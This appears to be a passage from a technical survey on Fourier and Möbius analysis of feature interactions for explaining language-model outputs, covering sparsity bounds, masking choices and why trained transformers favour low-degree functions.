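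To set the target as an R², we can leave the empty set out of L and replace ε with the unexplained variance. A surrogate with an R² of 0.9 then needs at most L²/(0.1 × variance) terms. Multiplying all outputs by ten does not change the ratio of L² to the variance, so the ratio is a better summary than L for logits. It equals 1 if f has a single interaction and 100 if f is an equal-weight sum of 100 features. The ratio is hard to measure because L includes all the small coefficients that an analyst cannot distinguish from zero using a sample of masks.

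### Real-valued outputs in a fixed range

Suppose that f is real-valued and has degree at most d, and that no output exceeds 1 in magnitude. For d = 1 it is easy to see that the coefficients have a small sum. Some mask gives every single-feature term the same sign as the constant, so on that mask the magnitudes all add up, and the total cannot be more than 1. For higher degrees no mask needs to line up all the terms. The Bohnenblust–Hille inequality, which goes back to a 1931 paper on infinite series, provides a weaker substitute:

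(Σ |F(T)|^p)^(1/p) ≤ B · max |f|, with p = 2d/(d+1), summing over all sets T.

The constant B depends on d but not on the number of features. The power p is 1 for d = 1 and approaches 2 as d grows. At p = 2 the inequality would only bound the total energy by 1, but any power below 2 also limits how evenly the energy can be spread over many coefficients. At most (B/t)^p coefficients have magnitude t or more, and the others hold at most t^(2−p)·B^p of the energy. If we keep only the larger coefficients and choose t so that this bound on the lost energy equals ε, we keep at most (B²/ε)^d terms.

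For d = 3 and ε = 0.1, the limit is 1,000 terms if B is 1, its lowest possible value, and 64,000 if B is 2. By comparison, 100 features form 166,750 non-empty sets of up to three. At d = 5 and B = 2, the limit exceeds the 79 million sets that 100 features can form, so the inequality does not restrict the number of terms.

How fast B grows with the degree d was an open problem until recently. The best bound had grown like exp(√(d·log d)), with a constant in the exponent. Ivanisvili (2026), in *Polynomial growth of Bohnenblust–Hille constants on the Hamming cube*, a September preprint, replaced this with a multiple of d^27 and did not try to optimise the power. Slote, Tseng and Volberg lowered the power to about 2.94. In October, Barbosa, Núñez-Alarcón and colleagues (2026) reached d^(5/2) times the cube of a logarithm in *Polynomial Bohnenblust–Hille Bounds and Hardy–Littlewood Inequalities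 for Finite Local Systems*. These results describe growth for large d and leave the leading constant unspecified, so they do not determine B for degree 3 or 5.

Aaronson and Ambainis conjectured that every function of degree d with outputs between −1 and 1 has a feature whose influence is at least some fixed power of (variance/d), up to a constant. Ivanisvili's preprint also proves this conjecture for functions whose coefficients have the same magnitude on all sets of the same size. All n features then have equal influence, which is at most d × variance/n. Combining the two bounds shows that the variance is at most a constant times d^55/n, so for a fixed degree, such a function becomes almost constant as the number of features grows.

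Eskenazis and Ivanisvili (2021), in *Learning low-degree functions from a logarithmic number of random queries*, used the Bohnenblust–Hille inequality to reduce the number of model calls. Their algorithm draws uniform masks, estimates each coefficient up to degree d as the average of the output times the parity, and sets every estimate below a threshold to zero. The older low-degree algorithm of Linial, Mansour and Nisan keeps all the estimates. Their small errors add up over about n^d terms, so it needs on the order of n^d·log n masks to keep the total error small. With thresholding, the inequality bounds both the number of estimates that remain and the energy lost by removing the others. The errors then no longer add up over n^d terms. All the estimates still have to be accurate at the same time, but this only takes a number of masks proportional to log n.

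Every method needs a number of masks that grows at least as fast as log n. If the number N of random masks is below about log₂ n, two given features agree on every mask with probability at least 1/n, and the data then cannot show which of them determines the output. *Learning low-degree functions* proves a lower bound of this kind for algorithms that must succeed with probability 1 − 1/(2n), and *Three lectures on Fourier analysis and learning theory* (2024) credits Eskenazis, Ivanisvili and Streck with the proof that log n is the best possible rate.

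For n = 100, the guarantee still requires too many model calls to be practical. The number of masks in the theorem is about 3,000·d²·B^(2d)/ε^(d+1), times log(n/δ), where δ is the allowed probability of failure. With d = 2, ε = 0.1, δ = 0.05 and the most favourable B, this is about 90 million model calls, compared with 2.6 million from the older algorithm's formula. The new bounds on B improve the dependence on degree. With the bound of Barbosa and colleagues, the factor B^(2d) grows like exp(5·d·log d), up to lower-order terms, instead of exp(C·d^(3/2)·√(log d)) for a constant C. The power of 1/ε stays the same.

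Logits are harder to handle because they have no fixed range. Dividing a logit by its largest magnitude over all masks puts the outputs between −1 and 1, but the error ε is then relative to the squared maximum, while R² is relative to the variance. Suppose a logit reaches a magnitude of 10 on some mask and has a variance of 4. After division by 10, the variance is 0.04, and an R² of 0.9 requires ε = 0.004. For degree 3, the limit on the number of terms becomes 15.6 million even with B = 1, which is 94 times the number of sets up to that size. The analyst also does not know the maximum, since a sample of masks can easily miss it.

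Explaining the model's probability instead of its logit would keep the outputs between 0 and 1. But the function that turns logits into probabilities is curved, so applying it to a simple sum of features generally creates interactions of every size, which removes the exact limit on their degree.

### Majority votes

A majority vote of many features has yes/no outputs and has most of its energy on small sets, yet no short list of terms reproduces it. With 101 features, each single feature has a coefficient of magnitude 0.08 and an energy of 0.0063. A surrogate needs 79 of these terms to reach an R² of 0.5, and all 101 give 0.64. The next-largest coefficients belong to the 166,650 triples, which share about 11 per cent of the energy equally, so raising R² from 0.64 to 0.7 takes another 93,000 terms.

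The theorems above do not exclude this. The vote has exact degree 101, so the limit of 4^(d−1) terms is 4^100. Its total influence is 8 and grows like √n, which is too fast for Friedgut's theorem to help. The single features and triples alone contribute more than 140 to L. The Bohnenblust–Hille inequality does not apply to the vote's low-degree part, because that part does not stay between −1 and 1. The single-feature terms alone reach a magnitude of 8 on the mask that keeps everything.

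If a model adds up weak evidence from many words, its output can be close to a weighted vote, and any surrogate with few terms will leave out most of the words that matter.

### Finding the large coefficients

An analyst who knows that few coefficients are large still has to find them. The algorithm of Eskenazis and Ivanisvili needs few masks when n is large enough, but it still computes an estimate for each of the roughly n^d candidate sets. Goldreich and Levin published a faster search in 1989, as part of a result in cryptography, and Kushilevitz and Mansour used it two years later to learn decision trees.

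The algorithm searches for every set T whose energy F(T)² is at least a threshold θ. It begins with all 2^n sets in one group and splits them into those that contain feature 1 and those that do not. If the total energy of either half is below θ, no set in that half can reach θ, so the algorithm discards it. It then splits each surviving group by feature 2, and so on. After n rounds, each surviving group contains a single set. If f is the parity of features 2 and 5, for example, one half has zero energy in each round, so only one group survives each time.

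The groups in any round do not overlap, so their energies add up to at most the average of f², which is 1 for yes/no outputs. At most 1/θ groups in each round can therefore have energy θ or more, and the search examines at most about 2n/θ groups in total. The search puts no limit on the size of a set, so it finds a parity of all 100 features as easily as a parity of two.

To run it, the analyst has to estimate a group's energy without listing its members. After k rounds, a group consists of all sets that contain a particular subset U of the first k features, no other feature from the first k, and any of the rest. The analyst draws a random state z for the remaining features and two independent random states x and y for the first k, runs the model on the masks (x, z) and (y, z), and multiplies the two outputs together with the parities of U at x and at y. The average of this product is the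 group's energy. For a fixed z, averaging the output times the parity of U over x cancels the terms for all sets outside the group, leaving a sum of parities of z weighted by the group's Fourier coefficients. By Parseval's identity, the square of this sum, averaged over z, is the group's energy. Because x and y are independent, the product estimates this square without bias.

For a decision tree with s leaves, the earlier bound implies that all coefficients worth keeping have a magnitude of at least ε/s. The search therefore sets its threshold at θ = (ε/s)², then uses further masks to estimate each coefficient it has found. The number of model calls grows polynomially with n, s and 1/ε.

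The number of model calls can be very large even when it grows only polynomially. For 100 features and θ = 0.01, which corresponds to a coefficient of 0.1, standard error bounds for the estimates give about 900 million model calls for a 95 per cent guarantee. The sparse Fourier transform in *SPEX* also chooses its masks deliberately, but it gets information about many groups from the same calls.

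### Why random masks make the search hard

Estimating the energy requires two masks that agree on every feature after the first k. Among independently drawn masks of 100 features, such pairs almost never occur in the early rounds. So an analyst who has only a file of random masks and outputs cannot run the search, and for one kind of function nobody knows an efficient alternative.

Suppose the output is the parity of an unknown subset of the n features. Without noise, each random mask gives one linear equation modulo 2, and slightly more than n masks are enough to find the subset by Gaussian elimination. If each output is wrong with probability 10 per cent, errors accumulate as elimination adds equations together. The sum of s equations is correct with probability 1/2 + 0.8^s/2. For s = 50, this exceeds 1/2 by less than 0.00001.

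*Noise-Tolerant Learning, the Parity Problem, and the Statistical Query Model* gives an algorithm that reduces the number of additions by starting with far more masks. The algorithm divides the features into a blocks of b features, then finds masks that agree on a whole block and adds them, which clears the block in one step. After a − 1 rounds, each remaining equation is the sum of at most 2^(a−1) original ones. With 100 features in four blocks of 25, each remaining equation combines at most eight original ones and is correct about 58 per cent of the time. But to find enough matches, the algorithm needs a·2^b masks, or 134 million in this example. In general, its running time and the number of masks it needs both grow like 2^(O(n/log n)). *Approximating the Number of Relevant Variables in a Parity Implies Proper Learning* (2024) says it is still the best known solution.

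Limiting the parity to k features reduces the number of masks to the order of k·log n, but the computation remains hard. Trying every set of ten features among 100 means testing 17 trillion candidates. *On learning k-parities with and without noise* (2015) identifies a running time of about "n choose k/2" as the barrier at constant noise rates, which would be 75 million steps here. *Approximating the Number of Relevant Variables* lists finding a polynomial-time algorithm for growing k as an open problem. It also shows that even approximating how many features the parity involves is as hard as finding them.

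The same problem is easy when the analyst can choose the masks. The analyst flips one feature on a random mask and compares the two outputs, which differ with probability 82 per cent if the feature belongs to the parity and 18 per cent if it does not. Forty pairs per feature, or 8,000 model calls in all, are enough to identify the whole set with at least 95 per cent confidence.

A language model that returns the same logit every time has no random errors of this kind. But when an analyst looks for one large interaction, the other terms of f vary from mask to mask and obscure it much as random errors would. In interaction discovery, the analyst can usually avoid the hardness of noisy parity by choosing the masks. It matters when someone reuses a fixed collection of random masks, and whether a search is feasible then depends on the size of the hidden interaction.

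## How the basis and the masks change what looks sparse

The term counts in the last two sections depend on the Fourier basis and on uniform masks. The same function can have one term in one basis and a thousand in another. Masking fewer features, or changing what replaces the masked ones, can move most of a function's energy from large sets to single features.

### ANDs, ORs and parities in both bases

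Let x_i equal 1 if the mask keeps feature i and 0 if it does not. The parity function of feature i alone is 1 − 2x_i, so the parity of a set U is the product of these factors over the members of U. Multiplying out the product gives one AND for each subset T of U, with weight (−2)^|T|. Doing this for every parity in f converts Fourier coefficients into Möbius coefficients:

I(T) = (−2)^|T| · Σ F(S), summing over all sets S that contain T.

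In the earlier example, where f equals 4 if the mask keeps both features, F({1,2}) is 1 and F({1}) is −1. The formula gives I({1,2}) = 4 · 1 = 4 and I({1}) = −2 · (−1 + 1) = 0, as it should.

In the other direction, as in the earlier argument about yes/no functions, an AND of k features is a sum of 2^k parities with weights of 1/2^k or −1/2^k. An OR equals 1 unless the mask hides all k features, so it is 1 minus the product of the factors 1 − x_i. That gives 2^k − 1 ANDs, with weight +1 for sets of odd size and −1 for sets of even size. For ten features, including any constant term:

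| Function of ten features | Möbius terms | Largest Möbius coefficient | Fourier terms | Largest Fourier coefficient, leaving out the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 1 | 1 | 1,024 | 1/1,024 |
| OR | 1,023 | 1 | 1,024 | 1/1,024 |
| Parity | 1,024 | 1,024 | 1 | 1 |

ORs describe redundant evidence. If two sentences in a prompt both contain the answer, either is enough, and the pair gets a negative Möbius coefficient that cancels the double counting. In *SPEX*, Kang and colleagues interpret negative interactions this way. When a vision-language model described a photograph of a dog with a basketball, different parts of the dog interacted negatively with each other.

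An OR needs many Möbius terms because the Möbius basis starts from the fully masked input and adds features. If we start from the intact input and use products of "masked" indicators instead of "kept" indicators, the OR needs two terms and the AND needs 1,024. In the Fourier basis, swapping "kept" and "masked" only changes the signs of coefficients for sets of odd size.

Bounding the degree limits how much the choice of basis can affect sparsity. If no interaction has more than d features, each term in one basis becomes at most 2^d terms in the other. That is at most 4 terms for a pair and 8 for a triple, so a function with a few small interactions is sparse in both bases.

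The scale of the coefficients also affects which interactions appear largest. The Banzhaf interaction index averages the joint effect of a set T over uniform masks of the other features, and it equals (−2)^|T| · F(T), where F(T) is the Fourier coefficient of T. A pair with a coefficient of 0.1 has an index of 0.4, while a set of five features with a coefficient of 0.02 has an index of −0.64.

### Noise in the Möbius basis

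Suppose each output of the model includes an independent random error with variance σ². A Fourier coefficient averages all 2^n outputs with plus or minus signs, so its error has variance σ²/2^n. Over all 2^n coefficients, these variances add up to σ², the error variance of a single output.

A Möbius coefficient adds and subtracts the model's outputs for all 2^|T| subsets of T without dividing by their number. If each output has an independent error with variance σ², the coefficient's error has variance 2^|T|·σ². With a typical error of 0.01 in each logit, the coefficient's typical error is 0.014 for a single feature, 0.32 for a set of ten and 10 for a set of twenty. A model with 20 features and no interactions would appear to have Möbius coefficients of about 0.6 (root mean square). Even when a model's outputs are repeatable, rounding and many small irregular effects can act like such errors.

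This problem affected the algorithm that Kang and colleagues proposed in *Learning to Understand* in 2024. The algorithm works as follows:

1. It runs the model on 2^b chosen masks, with b much smaller than n, and computes the Möbius transform of this small table. Each number in the result is the sum of a group of f's Möbius coefficients.
2. It repeats the queries with further features masked. If a group contains only one non-zero coefficient, masking a feature removes that coefficient when the feature belongs to its set and leaves it unchanged otherwise. The pattern of changes identifies the set.
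3. It subtracts the coefficient from the other sums that include it. This can leave another group with a single non-zero coefficient, and the process continues.

When interactions involve only a few features, the second step uses a design from group testing that masks many features at once. In simulations with 1,000 features and 100 non-zero coefficients, the algorithm recovered the function exactly from about 100,000 of the 10^301 possible masks.

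Kang and colleagues also proved a result for noisy data, but they added errors of a fixed variance to the sums in the first step, not to the model's outputs. Independent errors in the outputs would give some of these sums a variance of 2^b·σ², which grows with the number of interactions because b must.

A year later, in *SPEX*, Kang and colleagues, including everyone who wrote the 2024 paper, reported that the 2024 algorithm fails in practice because the Möbius basis is not orthogonal and amplifies noise. *SPEX* searches in the Fourier basis instead and can convert its surrogate into ANDs afterwards. This conversion can lose ANDs of many features. An AND of ten features worth one unit consists of 1,024 Fourier coefficients of about 0.001 each, and if the surrogate leaves out the coefficient for the full set of ten, the AND's coefficient after conversion is zero.

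The choice of basis can affect the surrogate even when the feature sets are the same. LASSO, which penalises the sum of the absolute coefficients, gives different surrogates with ANDs and parities, whereas ordinary least squares on all sets of up to d features gives the same one because each family can express the other. Kang and colleagues found that LASSO on parities typically had a higher R² than existing methods that fit ANDs, and they attribute this to the properties of the Fourier transform.

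### Combining ANDs and ORs

*Defining and Quantifying AND-OR Interactions for Faithful and Concise Explanation of DNNs* (2023) adds ORs to the AND basis. It splits the output into an AND part and an OR part, choosing the split that minimizes the sum of the coefficients' absolute values. If a model's output is the AND of three features plus the OR of five others, the Möbius basis needs 32 terms and the combined family needs two. *Quantifying In-Context Reasoning Effects and Memorization Effects in LLMs* (2024) justifies the split by arguing that one type of interaction alone can hardly explain a network's complex inference concisely and faithfully. Papers from 2026 still use this split, including *How Does Parameter Pruning Reshape DNN Representations?* (2026).

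The combined family has about twice as many functions as there are masks, so infinitely many splits reproduce the output exactly. The method searches these splits for a sparse one, so a sparse result partly reflects this freedom. Parities still require a large total weight. A single AND or OR has a Fourier coefficient of at most 1/1,024 in magnitude on any given set of ten features, so a combination that equals the parity of that set needs weights whose absolute values add up to at least 1,024.

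The errors also still grow with the size of the set. *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Symbolic Concepts* (2023) notes that a small error in the output can strongly affect high-order interactions, and removes a learned noise term from the output before counting interactions. *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (2026) describes the same correction. These counts describe the adjusted output and can be lower than counts for the original output.

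### What uniform masks hide

Suppose a model's output rises by one unit only when the mask keeps all ten features in a particular set. A uniformly random mask keeps all ten with probability 1/1,024, so the variance of this AND's contribution is about 0.001. A single feature that adds one unit when kept contributes a variance of 0.25, about 256 times as much.

Suppose that the AND is worth five units and the model also adds one unit for an eleventh feature. The AND then contributes five of the six units of output for the intact input, but only 9 per cent of the variance under uniform masks. A surrogate with a constant and a term for the eleventh feature has an R² of 0.91, yet it predicts about 1 for the intact input. An analyst could truthfully report that the function is nearly linear under uniform masks and still miss the rule that produces most of the output for the intact input.

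Testing the surrogate on more random masks helps only if some of those masks keep every feature in the set. In *SPEX*, Kang and colleagues measure faithfulness on 10,000 random masks per input. About ten of these masks keep all the features in a given set of ten. For a set of twenty, the chance that even one mask keeps them all is 1 per cent.

The longer the input, the less often a uniform mask leaves it nearly intact. With 1,000 features, a uniform mask keeps 500 on average, with a standard deviation of 16, and keeps more than 600 about once in ten billion draws. R² under uniform masks therefore measures how well a surrogate predicts the model's behaviour on inputs with about half their features removed. It provides almost no evidence of how well the surrogate predicts behaviour when only a few are removed.

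### Other keep-probabilities

Fourier analysis also works if each feature stays with a probability p other than one half. The parity of a single feature gives way to

φ_i = (x_i − p) / √(p(1 − p)).

The function φ_i has mean 0 and mean square 1 under the new masks. Products of these functions over different sets are orthogonal, so Parseval's identity holds and the squared coefficients again divide the variance among the sets. At p = 1/2, φ_i is the parity of feature i with its sign reversed.

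To find the energy of an AND, we write each factor as x_i = p + √(p(1 − p))·φ_i. The squares of the two weights are p² and p(1 − p), which are in the ratio p to 1 − p. Multiplying k such factors spreads the squared coefficients over set sizes according to a binomial distribution with k trials and probability 1 − p. Leaving out the empty set gives an average degree of k(1 − p)/(1 − p^k). For an AND of ten features worth one unit:

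| Keep-probability p | Variance of a single feature worth one unit | Variance of the AND | Average degree of the AND | R² of the best linear fit to the AND |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.001 | 5.0 | 0.01 |
| 0.7 | 0.21 | 0.027 | 3.1 | 0.12 |
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.227 | 1.5 | 0.59 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.086 | 1.05 | 0.96 |

At p = 0.9, the AND of the ten features has more variance than a single feature of the same worth, so a sample of masks is much more likely to reveal that it matters. But the AND also looks more linear. At p = 0.99, a mask that hides any of the ten features usually hides only one, and removing one feature at a time cannot distinguish an AND from a sum. So when masks keep nearly every feature, a low average degree is weak evidence that the function is simple.

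Sparsity also changes with p. The parity of ten features has one non-zero coefficient at p = 1/2 and 1,024 at every other value between 0 and 1. If we drop the scaling factor from φ_i and set p to 0, the products become ANDs. The Möbius coefficients are therefore the limiting case for masks that hide everything, which is partly why they depend so heavily on nearly empty inputs.

The Shapley value averages a feature's effect over sets of the other features, giving each set size the same total weight. This is equivalent to drawing the keep-probability p uniformly between 0 and 1 before drawing each mask, so about 10 per cent of the weight falls on sets that keep at least nine-tenths of the other features. For an AND of ten features worth one unit, each feature has a Shapley value of 0.1, and the ten values add up to 1. The Banzhaf value, which averages the same effect over uniform masks, gives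 each feature 1/512, for a total of about 0.02.

The Shapley values are also the solution to a weighted linear regression that must fit the fully masked and intact inputs exactly. The masks that keep s of n features share a total weight proportional to 1/(s(n − s)). With 1,000 features, about 70 per cent of the weight goes to masks that keep at most 100 or at least 900. The Shapley weighting therefore gives nearly intact inputs far more influence than uniform masking does, but it gives just as much influence to inputs with almost every feature masked.

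Baniecki, Muschalik and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Similarity in Vision-Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions*, tested different keep-probabilities p on CLIP, a model that scores how well a caption matches an image. They fitted surrogates with terms for single features (image patches and pieces of text) and for pairs of features. A feature's overall score is its own term plus p times the sum of its pair terms, so the same pairs count for more when p is higher.

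On 1,000 inputs, p = 0.7 improved the surrogate's choice of important features when up to half of the input was missing, and p = 0.3 improved it when more was missing. In a second test, Baniecki and colleagues joined four labelled pictures into one image and checked whether the interactions linked each word to the right picture. With four words, the score was 0.81 for p = 0.3, 0.83 for p = 0.5, 0.85 for p = 0.7 and 0.86 for Shapley interactions, while random interactions would score 0.25. The scores varied by about 0.06 across inputs, so the choice of p made little difference to which pairs stood out. The surrogates had no terms for sets larger than pairs, where the calculation for the AND of ten predicts the biggest changes.

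### What replaces a masked feature

A mask specifies which features to remove, but the analyst also has to choose what to put in their place. In *SPEX*, Kang and colleagues replaced words with a placeholder for unknown words and blurred the masked cells of an image. Others delete words, paint patches black, insert an average value or prevent the model from attending to the masked part.

This choice can change both sparsity and degree. Suppose a model multiplies ten inputs, and all of them equal 1 in the case we want to explain. Under uniform masks, three replacement values give three very different functions:

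| Replacement value | Resulting function of the mask | Möbius terms | Fourier terms | Average degree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Output halves with each masked feature | 1,024 | 1,024 | 1.5 |
| 0 | AND of ten features | 1 | 1,024 | 5 |
| −1 | Parity of ten features | 1,024 | 1 | 10 |

The model and the input are the same in every row, so the average degree depends on both the model and how its inputs are removed.

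In a real network, the replacement can also push the output in one direction. In *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) describe an image classifier that correctly detected a brain tumour in a scan, but changed its prediction to "healthy" when they blacked out patches away from the tumour. They measure this missingness bias by comparing how often the model predicts each class on masked and intact inputs, and report that it correlates strongly with the fraction of features masked.

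No replacement for masked inputs worked best in all the tests on medical images, text and tables. Using the mean pixel value instead of black, or deleting words instead of inserting a placeholder, gave inconsistent results. For XGBoost, a decision-tree method, using the built-in handling of missing values increased the bias on two of the three tabular datasets.

Sridhar and colleagues examined predicted classes and single-feature scores, not interactions. How such a bias affects interactions depends on its shape:

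- If the logit falls by a fixed amount for each masked feature, the bias changes only the single-feature terms.
- If the bias grows with the square of the fraction masked, every pair gets a small interaction. Under uniform masks of 100 features, these pairs hold only 0.5 per cent of the bias's energy, because the number of masked features varies so little.
- If the model switches to a default answer once more than half of the input is missing, the bias is a majority vote of all the features, which no short list of terms reproduces.

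Sridhar and colleagues correct the bias by applying a linear transformation and a constant shift to the logits. They learn both from masked inputs, using the model's prediction on the intact input as the target. A single correction cannot create interactions larger than those already in the logits. They found that separate corrections for different masking rates reduced the bias further, but a correction that depends on the number of masked features can itself add interactions.

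In *Can We Faithfully Represent Absence States to Compute Shapley Values*, Ren, Zhou and colleagues (2021) had earlier treated the replacement value as something to learn. They used what they call causal patterns in the network to check whether a value removes a feature's information, and proposed a method for finding the best value.

Some results depend little on which values replace the masked features. *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions* (Baniecki, Biecek and Fumagalli, 2026) measures how the presence of one feature changes the importance score of another, and reports that its results for CLIP were robust to the masking strategy. Its main test for CLIP was whether interactions connected words with the right pictures. A method can pass that test with several replacement values even if those values lead to different average degrees.

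## Why trained networks tend towards low-order functions

Even a small network can compute the parity of 100 features with the right weights, so the degree of a trained network depends on which weights it ends up with. One line of research examines how common low-degree functions are among networks with random weights, and another examines which functions gradient descent, the standard training method, finds first. Most of this work uses binary inputs coded as +1 and −1, so the parity of features 1, 2 and 3 is the product x₁x₂x₃.

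### Random weights

Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, counted how often random weights produce each function. Their network had seven binary inputs, two hidden layers of 40 units and a yes/no output. There are 2^128, or about 3 × 10^38, yes/no functions of seven inputs, and the network can express almost all of them. Some functions came up repeatedly in a sample of ten billion weight settings, which would almost never happen if all functions were equally likely. The r-th most common function had a probability of about 1/(89·r), so the most common one had a probability of about 1 per cent. If this pattern holds for all 2^128 functions, their probabilities span 39 orders of magnitude, though a sample of ten billion can show only about ten of these directly.

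The common functions had output tables that compress well. But a function with a compressible table can still have high degree. For example, a one-line rule generates the output table of a seven-feature parity. Valle Pérez and colleagues also found that common functions tend to be less sensitive to changes in the input, a property closer to low degree than compressibility is.

For very wide networks, we can calculate the degree directly. *A Fine-Grained Spectral Perspective on Neural Networks* (2019) builds on research that treats such networks as Gaussian processes, which means that with random weights, the outputs on any two inputs follow a joint normal distribution. If the weights follow the same distribution for every feature, the covariance is a function Φ(t), where t is the share of features on which the two inputs agree minus the share on which they differ.

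With many features, t is close to ρ for two inputs with correlation ρ, so Φ(ρ) is the expected noise stability, Σ ρ^|T| · F(T)². The expected energy on sets of size k is therefore the coefficient of ρ^k in the power series of Φ. For one layer of ReLU units, which output their weighted sum if it is positive and zero otherwise, the series is

Φ(ρ) = 1/π + ρ/2 + ρ²/(2π) + ρ⁴/(24π) + …

For one layer of threshold units it is (2/π)·arcsin ρ, the same as for a large majority vote. Each further layer applies Φ again. With normally distributed weights, no bias terms and signals scaled to the same size in every layer, this gives:

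| Network | Energy on single features | Correlation between outputs at ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 layer of ReLU units | 73% | 0.87 |
| 10 layers of ReLU units | 26% | 0.66 |
| 1 layer of threshold units | 64% | 0.71 |
| 10 layers of threshold units | 1% | 0.015 |

In the last row, sets of more than ten features hold over 95 per cent of the energy. Random networks can therefore be strongly low- or high-degree, depending on their units and depth. Even with ReLU units, the bias towards single features weakens as depth increases.

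### Transformers compared with recurrent networks

Current language models are transformers, in which attention layers let each position take a weighted average of information from the others. In *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions*, Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues (2022) compared transformers with LSTMs, older recurrent networks that read their input one symbol at a time. They measured sensitivity as the probability that flipping one random bit changes a yes/no output. Multiplying this probability by the number of bits gives the total influence. A random Boolean function has a sensitivity of one half.

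The first experiments used random weights, mostly with inputs of 20 bits. When the weights came from wide distributions, transformers were much more likely than LSTMs to have very low sensitivity. With the smaller starting weights used in practice, both had low sensitivity, and transformers had somewhat less. But low sensitivity is not evidence of low degree if the network gives the same answer on almost every input, as the AND of 20 features does.

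This is less of a concern in their second experiment, where the networks had to fit equal proportions of both answers. Bhattamishra and colleagues gave random labels to 1,000 strings of 40 bits and trained transformers and LSTMs until they made no errors. Many functions on the 2^40 possible strings fit those 1,000 labels. Sensitivity rose during training in both architectures, but the transformers learned much less sensitive functions than the LSTMs.

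A third set of experiments used target functions that depend on only a few bits.

| Target function | Transformers | LSTMs |
|---|---|---|
| Parity of 4 bits out of 40 | Correct on new strings | Fit the training strings, but guess on new ones |
| Parity of all 40 bits | Fail | Correct on new strings |
| Random functions of 5 bits out of 50, with 10% of labels wrong | Correct on new strings for all ten functions | Below 75% on new strings |

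Recurrent networks and transformers differ in which functions they learn easily. A recurrent network can compute the parity of all 40 bits by storing one bit and updating it at each step, but it has trouble picking out four relevant bits. A transformer picks out the four bits easily, from as few as 2,500 training strings. This is an efficient search, since there are 91,390 ways to choose 4 bits from 40.

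The transformers learned every function of 3 bits out of 50 despite wrong labels, but Bhattamishra and colleagues could not get good results for 5 bits out of 100. They also caution that low sensitivity does not directly explain the success on sparse functions. Four-bit parity, for example, is sparse but is the most sensitive function of four bits.

### Why sensitive transformers are isolated

Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, explain the failure on full parity through the geometry of the weights. A transformer can represent parity, but the weights that do so are surrounded by weights that compute something much less sensitive. The argument runs as follows:

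1. An attention layer averages over all n positions. With fixed weights and no further amplification, flipping one input changes the result at any other position by an amount of order 1/n.
2. Parity has to change completely with every flip, so the network needs to amplify these small changes. Layer normalisation can do this. It divides each vector of activations by its standard deviation, which magnifies differences when the standard deviation is close to zero.
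3. Hahn and Rofin prove that the average squared amplification, multiplied by a constant that depends on the size of the weights, must be at least of order (total influence)/√(n·log n). For parity, the total influence is n, so this lower bound grows roughly like √n. With fixed weights, longer inputs require standard deviations ever closer to zero.
4. Suppose we now change all the weights by a tiny random amount. This shifts the activations just before each normalisation in a random direction. To keep the standard deviation near zero, the shift would have to land in a very small region of a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions, which is extremely unlikely. The amplification therefore drops, and so does the sensitivity.
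5. The original function has all its energy on the set of n features, while a function whose total influence is small relative to n can have little energy there. By Parseval's identity, the two functions must differ greatly in their outputs.

For yes/no outputs coded as +1 and −1, the mean squared change in the limit of long inputs is at least (total influence)/n minus a term that shrinks exponentially as the number of dimensions grows. For parity, the bound is close to 1, which is the error of a model that always outputs zero. The theorem requires the number of dimensions to exceed twelve times the number of layers. Meta's LLaMA 7B language model has 4,096 dimensions and 32 layers, so it easily meets this condition.

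To test the prediction, Hahn and Rofin trained small transformers on inputs of 4 to 30 bits, then added random noise to the weights and measured how much the outputs changed. For parity, this change grew by about 0.05 with each extra bit and approached 1 at 30 bits. It grew by 0.0018 per bit for majority votes and by only 0.00006 per bit for a function that copies the first bit.

They also trained transformers on 128, 256 or 512 of the 1,024 rows in the output tables of random functions of ten bits. When the trained models filled in the remaining rows, the resulting functions were less sensitive than the originals. New transformers trained on these filled-in tables were more robust to noise in their weights than transformers trained on the original tables. If training tends to find robust solutions, this would explain the preference for low sensitivity.

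An important limitation for interaction discovery is that the theorem penalises a function only if the function's average degree grows in proportion to n. The bound tends to zero for a majority vote, whose average degree is of order √n, and for a function whose interactions all have exactly twenty features. The theorem therefore gives a reason to expect that a model reading 1,000 words does not depend on the parity of all of them, but no reason to expect interactions among pairs and triples rather than sets of twenty.

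*Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (Kövér, Butoi and colleagues, 2026) extends this work and shows even more clearly that such theorems do not imply low degree. It proves that for almost every choice of weights, once the input is long enough, a transformer has many inputs whose output does not change when any single bit is flipped. Parity has no such inputs, so random weights almost surely fail to compute it on long inputs. The same is true of copying the first bit, because flipping that bit always changes the output. The theorem therefore rules out a function with a single interaction of degree 1, but allows majority votes, which have energy on sets of every odd size.

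Kövér and colleagues found that transformers do learn to copy the first bit at the lengths tested, and they stress that the theorem holds only for sufficiently long inputs. For a model with the dimensions of LLaMA 7B, the theorem would guarantee at least about n^59 insensitive inputs, which is more than the total number of inputs, 2^n, until n reaches about 535. So the guarantee cannot start at any shorter length, and it may start far later.

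### How small interactions help training find larger ones

These results describe the weights but not the steps by which training reaches them. Abbe, Boix-Adsera and colleagues (2021), in *The staircase property*, identify a class of functions for which gradient-based training can build up large interactions from small ones. A function has the staircase property if each of its large interactions can be reached through a chain of smaller ones, adding features along the way. An example is

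f = x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃.

We can see how the chain helps by looking at one ReLU unit with weights w₁, …, wₙ in a network whose current output is g. Gradient descent changes wᵢ in proportion to the average of (f − g)·A·xᵢ, where A is 1 on inputs that activate the unit and 0 on all others.

- At the start, the weights are close to zero and a positive bias keeps the unit active on every input, so A = 1. The average of f·xᵢ is the Fourier coefficient of feature i alone. It is 1 for x₁ and 0 for every other feature, so only w₁ grows.
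- When w₁ is larger than the bias, the unit is active only if x₁ = +1, so A = (1 + x₁)/2. The push on w₂ is now half the sum of the coefficients of {2} and {1,2}, or 1/2. The push on w₃ is still zero, because f has no interactions on {3} or {1,3}.
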